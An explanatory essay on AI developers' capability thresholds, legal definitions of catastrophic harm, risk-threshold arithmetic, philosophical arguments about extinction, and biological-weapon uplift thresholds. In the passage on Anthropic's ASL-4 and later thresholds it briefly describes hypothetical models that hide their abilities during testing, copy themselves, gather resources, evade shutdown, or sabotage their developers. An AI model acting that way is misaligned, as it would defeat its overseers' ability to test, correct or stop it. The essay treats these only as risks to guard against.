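# AI capability thresholds below existential risk, and where catastrophic concern should begin

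## What a capability threshold is, and how the levels are ordered

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model requires stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in advance. A typical one describes a model that could help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches this threshold should guard the model's files more closely and block dangerous requests. Most published thresholds are below the point where anyone claims humanity's survival is at stake.

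Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorted risk into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in early 2025 its models were at level two. Around then, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, whose president, Mike Froman, asked him "at what level is it existential?" Froman also asked how anyone would recognise level three, and whether a company could go back down from it. According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that a level-two model is powerful but its risks resemble those of other technologies. At level three, an unskilled person could do, just by following the model's instructions, what then took something like a PhD in virology. He thought Anthropic might reach level three that year. He did not say which level would be existential, and the conversation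 moved on to how a model would refuse such requests.

The question may have had no answer on Anthropic's scale, because the levels describe what a model can do or help somebody do, while "existential" describes how bad the outcome is. The reply could also be read as evasive. Anthropic planned much stricter precautions for level three without claiming that a level-three model could end humanity. That may be a sensible place to get strict, or it may be too early, with the heaviest measures belonging at higher levels, or already too late.

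### Two kinds of catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even though people would survive. A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale from which humanity could recover, such as a pandemic that killed one person in ten but left the survivors able to rebuild.

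An intermediate threshold is a capability threshold set below the level at which the model itself is thought to endanger humanity's survival. A model at this threshold may still, with bad luck, contribute to harm far larger than its developer planned for. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) had in mind events on the order of thousands of deaths, but added in a footnote that the worst cases "could be significantly worse than even this".

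### Ability, compute and risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, shows how a developer can set a threshold. Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. A description of such a path, including its actors and steps, is called a threat model. Google then determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need for the path to work, and that minimum becomes the threshold.

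Capability thresholds apply to what a model can do without its safeguards, so a chatbot that refuses every question about anthrax can still be over the line. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model counted as level three if it already had the dangerous ability or could gain it through extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. The reasoning was that someone who stole a copy of the model could probably train it to stop refusing for about that much money.

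Anthropic also measured the danger against a baseline of what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. This answers Froman's last question, at least in principle, because a model could drop from level three to level two if biological or cyber defences improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, since otherwise each developer could use the others' models to justify relaxing its own precautions.

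A rule can instead set a limit on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and require extra care for any model above it. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts and doesn't need biologists or hackers to check it. But compute is only a proxy for dangerous ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Amodei told CFR that these improvements cut the cost of a given level of model intelligence roughly fourfold a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations this year, and the whole saving shows up as less compute, the same ability will take about 2.5 × 10^25 operations next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. A limit fixed at 10^26 would miss both later models. It can also catch a large model that is no good at anything dangerous.

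Anthropic's first policy used compute only to schedule tests. The company promised to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute it would take to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. A model that just missed the warning at one test would grow at most fourfold before the next, leaving a safety margin of at least a factor of 1.5. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to support such a precise number.

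A weakness of capability thresholds, compared with compute limits, is that someone has to find out what the model can do. Amodei conceded to CFR that developers don't truly know this until a million people have the model.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. "The model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen" is a capability threshold. "The yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people must stay below one in ten thousand" would be a risk threshold (the numbers are only illustrative). A model can cross the capability threshold and stay within the risk threshold if its safeguards hold or if hardly anyone attempts an attack. Google assesses whether a model has reached a capability level, and then separately whether the risk left over after safeguards is acceptable. For the second assessment, it considers how well the safeguards work,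 how widely it will release the model, how often related harms have happened before, and what other public models can already do. Anthropic had excluded that last factor from its baseline in 2023. Google acknowledges that such assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

### Where the policies came from

The idea of tying safeguards to tested abilities came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, as Anthropic acknowledged in its statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. Anthropic was the first major AI company to adopt the idea, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. A developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards is generally called a safety framework.

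Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological material. A laboratory that handles harmless bacteria needs little more than a clean bench, while one that handles Ebola virus needs sealed rooms and air-supplied suits. The analogy is appealing because precautions increase with the danger, so nobody has to ban the work.

Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety levels is imperfect. People can study the pathogens at the top of the biosafety scale, but in 2023 nobody had built a level-four AI model, so the company could not confidently say what one would look like or what would contain it. It defined levels two and three and promised to define level four before training a level-three model, an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it". The biosafety scale also stops at level four, while Anthropic expected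 its own to go further.

The analogy was also inconsistent in a second way, which caused more trouble later. Amodei explained biosafety levels to the Council as a ranking of how dangerous pathogens are. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic had treated them as sets of precautions, and said that its own levels also referred mainly to precautions. It allowed "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that needs level-three measures. The shorthand became standard, at least in conversation, and people came to understand the numbers as a scale of how dangerous the models were.

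OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind's first framework dates from 17 May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Amodei's recollection at the Council that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months fits OpenAI better than Google. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver.

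### The order of the levels as Amodei described it

Amodei went through all five levels on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, a few months before the Council event. The official text is the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

ASL-1 is for systems that clearly cannot cause a catastrophe. His example was Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. He said they sometimes gave out information about weapons that a search engine would not find, but nobody could combine it into a complete and dangerous whole. They also could not copy themselves and keep running without human help.

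At ASL-3 a model adds to what non-state actors can do. States can already do much of this harm, so the change comes from the number of other people who could. At the Council, Amodei roughly estimated that this number would rise from tens of thousands of people able to do "these highly destructive things" to tens of millions once such models were available without safeguards. If the share of people willing to use the ability stayed the same, the number of potential attackers would also rise about a thousandfold. Amodei suspected that the share would not stay the same. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the people with the skills today mostly have careers and reputations to lose, and that few of them have wanted to do something horrific. A model that gives everyone else the skills removes that protection. The argument depends on attackers mainly lacking good instructions, and testing that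 requires evidence about laboratory work.

ASL-4 covers both misuse and autonomy. For misuse, the threshold is a model that could strengthen an already knowledgeable state or become the main way anyone would attempt such an attack. For autonomy, meaning what a model might do without anybody directing it, the threshold is some amount of acceleration in AI research. Amodei also expected testing to get harder at this level, since a model might be clever enough to hide what it can do. He said the bad actor at ASL-4 could be a human or the model, whereas at ASL-3 it is a human.

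ASL-5 is the point at which models could exceed humanity at any of these tasks. He gave it one sentence.

The whole scheme has an if-then form. If a model shows a certain ability, then certain safeguards must be in place. Amodei preferred this to imposing heavy burdens on models that are not yet dangerous, partly because he thought it was dangerous to raise false alarms.

Anthropic's 2023 policy hints that the existential level would be somewhere around ASL-5, though Anthropic did not draw the line there. The company guessed then that an ASL-4 model might copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, but that people could still stop it with a focused effort. It suggested that a system able to survive in the long term against "concerted human resistance", or to automate scientific research entirely, might belong above ASL-4. Surviving resistance is close to what makes a catastrophe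 existential, because people may never recover from a disaster they cannot stop. The inference is shaky, however, because an ASL-4 model could start something irreversible without being able to withstand resistance itself, for example if a hostile state used it or if it sped up the making of its own successors.

### The names in use now

Anthropic's numbered levels no longer define its future thresholds. In October 2024 the company restricted "ASL" to groups of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds, so Amodei was using the term in its older sense when he spoke of an "ASL-3 model" at the Council. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each next level in turn, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its first policy, for example, had placed two quite different abilities at level three. The first was giving a substantial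 boost to would-be mass killers, and the second was showing early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company concluded that the second ability, at the degree it had first specified, did not require level-three safeguards. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used the numbers only to label its current protections for existing models.

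| Developer and date of policy or usage | Names of the steps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-1, ASL-2, ASL-3, ASL-4 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; Novel chemical/biological weapons production; Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; Automated R&D in key domains |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | High; Critical |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracked Capability Level; Critical Capability Level |

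These names change often, so the dates matter. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version as current on 2 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. OpenAI was still using the old names on 1 September, when it placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*.

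Companies can also use the same word for different levels of risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up unprecedented new ones. Google's Critical Capability Levels mark the point where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, so Google's "Critical" may be closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical". In April 2026, Google added Tracked levels for some kinds of risk, to identify lesser but still significant dangers earlier.

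Froman's question would get much the same answer today. Anthropic now counts existential threats among the catastrophic risks its policy covers, but it describes none of its four thresholds as existential. The closest is the threshold for misaligned systems, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It applies when such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of "a later global catastrophe".

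## How large and how likely a harm must be to count as catastrophic

A harm threshold is the amount of death or damage at which a law or policy counts an event as catastrophic. AI policy has no agreed threshold, and the lowest figure in use is less than one hundred-millionth of the world's population. Under California law, one incident that seriously injures 51 people is enough, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of the whole world.

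### The figures in laws and company policies

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property loss. All of the harm must come from a single incident, so a few deaths a week for years would not qualify. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The legislature did not specify how probable a "material" risk has to be.

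An earlier draft set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The lower figure may last a while, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to its definition of catastrophic risk.

New York adopted California's definition. The state's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment that replaced this definition, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures, more than 50 people or $1 billion, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

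The European Union sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. Its AI Act regulates "systemic risk", roughly a risk that comes with the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers who sign the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice for such models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each developer sets its own tiers of risk and has to justify the level it accepts. The AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and one death is enough for an incident to count as serious.

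OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company described this as a deliberately high bar. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and Europe, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The two documents nevertheless share a capability threshold. OpenAI calls it High in the first and Tier 2 in the second, and describes it in nearly identical words as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. This threshold stayed the same even though the harm threshold dropped from thousands of deaths to about 50. One explanation is that a working biological weapon could pass either figure. But the lack of change also suggests that OpenAI did not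 calculate the capability threshold from a number of deaths.

The financial figures differ even more than the casualty figures. California sets its threshold at $1 billion or 50 casualties, which is $20 million per casualty. OpenAI sets its threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of casualties, which is something like $100 million per casualty. This difference matters for cyberattacks, which mostly cause financial harm. The US government estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion. An AI-driven attack of that size would probably pass California's harm threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

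Anthropic declines to use any of these numbers. A footnote in its current policy gives "catastrophic" its plain meaning, cites existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and leaves figures like California's to separate compliance documents. The policy comes closest to a number in its upper biological threshold, which uses COVID-19 as a comparison. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition and a severe harm under OpenAI's. It's unclear whether it would count under Anthropic's footnote, even though the company's first policy was written with thousands of deaths in mind.

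These differences are easier to understand given what the definitions are for. SB 53 mainly makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, so a low figure doesn't burden them very much. OpenAI uses "severe harm" to decide which models it must hold back until safeguards are ready, so a figure of 50 there could be much more burdensome.

### From fifty deaths to everyone

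All of these events can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where each step is an order of magnitude, or ten times as many deaths. The table assumes a world population of 8.3 billion.

| Event | Deaths | Orders of magnitude below extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in California and New York | more than 50 (serious injuries also count) | 8.2 |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | thousands (grave injuries also count) | 6 to 7 |
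| Harm that OpenAI associates with its Critical biological level | millions | 3 to 4 |
| COVID-19 | about 7 million reported; about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate | about 3 |
| A pandemic that kills one person in ten | 830 million | 1 |
| A war that kills 99% of humanity | 8.2 billion | 0.004 |
| Extinction | 8.3 billion | 0 |

Extinction would kill about 170 million times as many people as the smallest harm that legally counts as catastrophic. On a logarithmic scale between the two, the halfway point is around 640,000 deaths, roughly what malaria kills in a year. The thresholds in the American statutes and OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" are in the lower half, and the death toll of COVID-19 is well into the upper half.

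The last two rows have almost the same death count, though one disaster leaves 83 million survivors and the other leaves none. Several philosophers think this is the most important distinction of all. The table also leaves out how likely each event is, which is a more immediate gap.

### Adding likelihood

Unlike harm thresholds, risk thresholds limit how likely a harm may be as well as how severe. Other dangerous industries have used such limits for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews them for AI developers and regulators. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.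 Many industries also have a middle range, where operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators often draw a curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, both on logarithmic scales. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, because regulators tolerate large accidents less often than small ones. An activity whose curve rises above the line is too dangerous to continue as it is.

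Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Britain's limits for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end. Under those limits, the risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths reaches 1 in 10,000.

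Suppose a regulator accepted exactly that risk from AI. The expected loss is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

A regulator who cares only about expected deaths should then also allow 0.1 expected deaths a year from accidents of any other size. For a disaster that kills a million people, the permitted probability is 0.1 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. For a disaster that kills everyone, it is 0.1 divided by 8.3 billion, or about 1 in 80 billion a year.

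In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly 1 in a million a year. That is about 80,000 times the limit just calculated. No test of an AI model could show that its risk was below that limit. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of AI killing everyone amounts to 8,300 expected deaths a year, against an allowance of 0.1.

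Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry has a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. In general the permitted probability for N deaths is

p(N) = p₀ × (N₀ / N)^a

where p₀ is the probability already accepted for N₀ deaths. If a is 1, the limit keeps expected deaths equal. The Dutch rule corresponds to a = 2. With the same starting point of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, the two rules diverge quickly.

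| Deaths | Equal expected deaths (a = 1) | Large losses weighted more (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8.3 billion | about 1 in 80 billion | about 1 in 700 quadrillion |

One argument for the steeper curve is that a disaster that kills a million people can also overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, while a thousand accidents with the same total death toll, spread over many years, would not. The objection is that it isn't obvious why a victim should count for less because fewer others died on the same day. If the extra weight is meant to account for the knock-on damage, it would be clearer to estimate that damage directly.

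Either way, applying these rules to extinction means extrapolating a long way. The standard diagram that Koessler and colleagues reproduce stops at 10,000 deaths, nearly six orders of magnitude short of extinction. Regulators drew such lines with reactors and chemical tankers in mind, and had no reason to ask whether the lines should stay straight all the way to extinction.

### Two proposals for AI

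Koessler and colleagues want to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. First, someone decides how much risk is acceptable, ideally a regulator, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Analysts then map the paths from a model to the harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold. Developers base their decisions mainly on it because they can test a model's abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of an attack.

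This procedure would give biological and cyber thresholds a common unit. Without one, a company could easily accept far more risk in one area than the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues also think that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is, and that this can make thresholds too strict.

The difficulty is the estimates. AI has caused few disasters to learn from, and a company that knows the limit has an incentive to arrive at a number just below it. One remedy that Koessler and colleagues suggest is to split a scenario into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder to aim for a particular answer, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If five assessors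 each put the chance of success at 20%, the combined chance is 1 in 3,125. If each says 10%, it is 1 in 100,000. A twofold disagreement at every step has become a 32-fold disagreement about the result. (The percentages are only illustrative.)

For this reason Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them, at least until the estimates improve.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on acting early. They recommend setting a threshold at the point where a model "substantially" increases a risk, well before the risk is severe. For models that anyone will be able to download, they suggest stopping when the model is about halfway to a human expert's ability, because users can bypass or remove nearly all existing safeguards and a developer cannot take back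 a model once people have copied it. They prefer thresholds that are "good, not perfect" to waiting for better data.

They also recommend multiplying likelihood by impact, with impact graded in bands such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths. The bands in their example go up to 10 million deaths, almost three orders of magnitude below extinction. Some of the risks they consider may cause no deaths, including large-scale discrimination and the loss of trust in society.

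The two proposals differ most over benefits. Koessler and colleagues would weigh a model's benefits when setting the limit, so a more useful model could justify a higher risk. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. That absolute rule is hard to apply to probabilities, because any powerful model has some minute chance of contributing to mass death. Raman and colleagues seem to accept this, since they allow that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using it successfully. The rule therefore still needs a threshold below which a risk is tolerable, and they leave governments and developers to set it.

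Neither proposal gives a figure for extinction, but Koessler and colleagues say the margin of safety should be larger for more consequential and irreversible harms. Extinction is the most irreversible harm, so the size of its margin depends on what would be lost besides the lives of those who died.

### Why extinction may be a different kind of loss

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. The second is worse than the first, and the third is worse than the second. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater.

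Parfit believed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He expected most people to think the opposite, because they would compare the number of deaths. At today's population, the war that kills 99% would kill 8.2 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill 83 million more. But civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If 1% survive, they can rebuild, and nearly all of human history may still be to come, but all of that future is lost if nobody survives. Parfit thought this should persuade people who want as much happiness as possible, and also people who care more about science, art or progress towards a just society.

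Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, quantified the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, then 10^16 people are still to come. Bostrom considered this figure conservative because it excludes settlement of other planets. He calculated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives).

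If extinction in the worked example is counted as 10^16 lives lost instead of 8.3 billion, an allowance of 0.1 expected deaths a year limits its yearly probability to 1 in 100 quadrillion. That limit is about a million times stricter than 1 in 80 billion, and fairly close to the one the Dutch-style rule gave for quite different reasons.

Ord's case depends partly on the number of future people. He also argues that extinction would betray past generations, who built things for their successors to carry on, and that it might remove the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons.

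He also makes the practical argument that societies normally learn to manage a danger through trial and error. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. Nobody can study human extinction afterwards, so precautions against it have to work without an earlier case to learn from. This argument holds even for someone who gives no weight to future people.

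### Replies

Many philosophers doubt that we owe anything to people who might never exist. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. People who are never born do not suffer from missing out on life. On this view, the harm in the second step of Parfit's comparison is the loss of 83 million lives, plus whatever the dying lose from knowing that nobody will come after them. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argued that this second loss is larger than it sounds. He imagined a world in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early, and suggested that much of what people do, from cancer research to writing books, would then seem pointless to them.

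Narveson's view has a well-known problem, which Parfit described in the same book. Suppose one generation uses up the world's resources and its descendants live badly. That choice also changed which children were born, so those descendants would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the choice hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most people think the earlier generation did something wrong. So it's hard to justify ignoring people just because their existence depends on our choices, and philosophers haven't agreed on a theory that avoids all of these problems.

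David Thorstad offers another reply in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He accepts that future people count but questions how many there will be. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction every century, it probably won't last a billion years, and surviving this century only means facing that risk again in the next. With a constant risk r per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. Ord put the total existential risk for the coming century at about 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect only five more centuries, or 50 billion lives at 10 billion per century. That is six times the present population but 200,000 times smaller than Bostrom's figure.

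Ord expects the risk to fall because he thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether that safer period will arrive. The people most worried about extinction this century can justify astronomical estimates of the value at stake only if they are quite optimistic about later centuries.

Most future lives might also contain more suffering than happiness. If so, losing the billion years in Parfit's argument would make extinction less bad.

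Another reply uses Parfit's premise to support concern about lesser disasters. A war or pandemic that leaves survivors could still make later extinction more likely by destroying international cooperation or leaving power with people who care less about safety. Ord calls such conditions existential risk factors. Suppose a pandemic kills 10 million people and raises the chance of a later existential catastrophe by only one in a million. If 10^16 lives are at stake, as Bostrom estimates, the indirect loss is 10 billion expected lives, a thousand times the direct deaths. Someone who accepts Bostrom's number would then have a strong reason to prevent the pandemic, but mostly because of what might follow it.

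Past disasters give some grounds for doubt. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, and European civilisation carried on. A disaster can also frighten people into taking precautions, which may lower the later risk. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for an AI catastrophe. The argument is more convincing for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or above than for one that just passes California's threshold of 50, because an event that small is unlikely to alter the course of civilisation. The argument does mean that intermediate and existential dangers overlap.

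### How people judge the comparison

Parfit was right about how most people would answer. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested his question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people (a change from Parfit's middle outcome) and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater.

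In the British public sample, only 23% of those who reached this question chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying. This is lower than one might expect, because the experiment's second step adds 20% of the population to the dead, or about 1.7 billion people today, rather than the 1% in Parfit's original. The larger step makes extinction look worse by comparison.

Schubert and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking about the victims and not about the future, so they tested several other versions of the question. The share who thought extinction was uniquely bad rose to 44% when the question was about zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone. It also rose when the question explicitly prompted participants to consider the long-term consequences. These results fit that suspicion, since people gave more weight to the end of the species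 when they had fewer human deaths to think about or a reminder of what comes later.

The largest change came when Schubert and colleagues told participants that a surviving humanity would have a very long future, better than the present in every way. Then 77% found extinction uniquely bad. This shows that most people can follow Parfit's reasoning and accept its conclusion if they are told to assume a good future. It doesn't show that they expect one, and whether to expect one is among the points on which the philosophers disagree.

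These results make it hard to base a risk threshold on public opinion. Koessler and colleagues note that some regulators have set limits by looking at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive. People don't knowingly accept a risk of extinction in everyday life, so a regulator would have to ask them directly, and the share who see extinction as uniquely bad could be 23% or 77% depending on how the question described the future.

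## Biological and chemical weapons: the step from known to novel agents

By May 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had adopted nearly the same capability threshold for biological weapons, according to the *Issue Brief* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six belong. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Four of the six had further thresholds, including some for experts who might use a model to make a new kind of weapon.

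### From a path to harm to a threshold

Google's rule sets the threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" that a path to severe harm requires. In a biological attack, that path involves choosing a weapon, getting materials and equipment, making the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. The attacker already has some of what these stages require, so a model matters most where it supplies something the attacker lacks and can't easily get elsewhere.

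In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and university-trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths, while its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Money and equipment were evidently not enough for biological weapons. The cult also needed practical skill, including the ability to work out why something had failed, and a good enough AI model might have supplied part of that skill.

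What an attacker lacks depends on who they are. A science graduate working alone may lack practical know-how that any experienced laboratory has. A well-funded team of biologists has that know-how and may lack only the judgement of the few people in the world who could design a new weapon. A model could probably provide what the graduate lacks well before it could provide what the team lacks, which is why several developers have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons.

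The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Crossing the threshold doesn't show that an attack has become likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that an amateur has a 10% chance of getting the science right and a 1% chance of managing everything else, so that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A model that raises the first figure to 80% makes success eight times as likely. That is a large uplift, but more than 99 attempts in 100 would still fail. The danger the model adds also depends on how many people would try.

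Chemical weapons fit this scheme less well. A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and release, and materials may be scarcer than knowledge. Models also still make serious mistakes. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, told Anthropic that it would save an attacker time in gathering published information, but they also found occasional errors and careless reasoning that would make an attempt fail.

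### The lower threshold: known weapons in more hands

The case for the lower threshold rests largely on Amodei's estimate that unguarded models would raise the number of people able to mount a highly destructive attack from tens of thousands to tens of millions. The expected number of attempts per year is the number of people able to make one multiplied by the share who try each year. If 30,000 people are able and one in ten million of them tries each year, we should expect one attempt about every 330 years. If 30 million are able and the share stays the same, we should expect three a year.

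The share is a guess, but it is evidently not zero. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The estimate also assumes that a model would make nearly all of those extra people able. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, objects that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If there are 30 million novices, enabling 0.01% of them would add 3,000 people to the 30,000 who are already able, a 10% increase. Enabling all of them would produce Amodei's thousandfold increase. Either could count as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's wording, but only an increase close to Amodei's would justify the alarm.

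Other developers have tried to narrow this. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and use a weapon, and one of Meta's requires that small groups could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. Nobody has quantified either word. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers still have to judge what "significant" help means, and that this makes their thresholds hard to compare.

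Here are the main thresholds in brief. Those for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the versions that the forum collected in May 2025.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert could reliably make and use a weapon | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training, with weapons that could cause a catastrophe | A well-resourced team could develop new weapons of at least COVID-19's scale without a world-leading specialist |
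| Google, April 2026 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills could succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Further scenarios for highly skilled attackers |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for someone with a science education to make and use a known weapon, or for an expert to make a new one | Critical: meaningful help for an expert to make a highly dangerous new weapon, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known one |
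| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for a novice to make a known weapon | Critical: an expert could make a highly dangerous new weapon, or a model with tools could make one without human intervention |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, which roughly matches the person with a science education in Microsoft's High level. Microsoft also considers people with less training, and assigns its top level to the ability to equip them with a known weapon. It therefore weighs how little skill the attacker needs against how new and dangerous the weapon is, and treats some combinations of the two as equally serious. That seems right in principle, since a very large number of people with an old weapon could be as dangerous as a few people with a new one.

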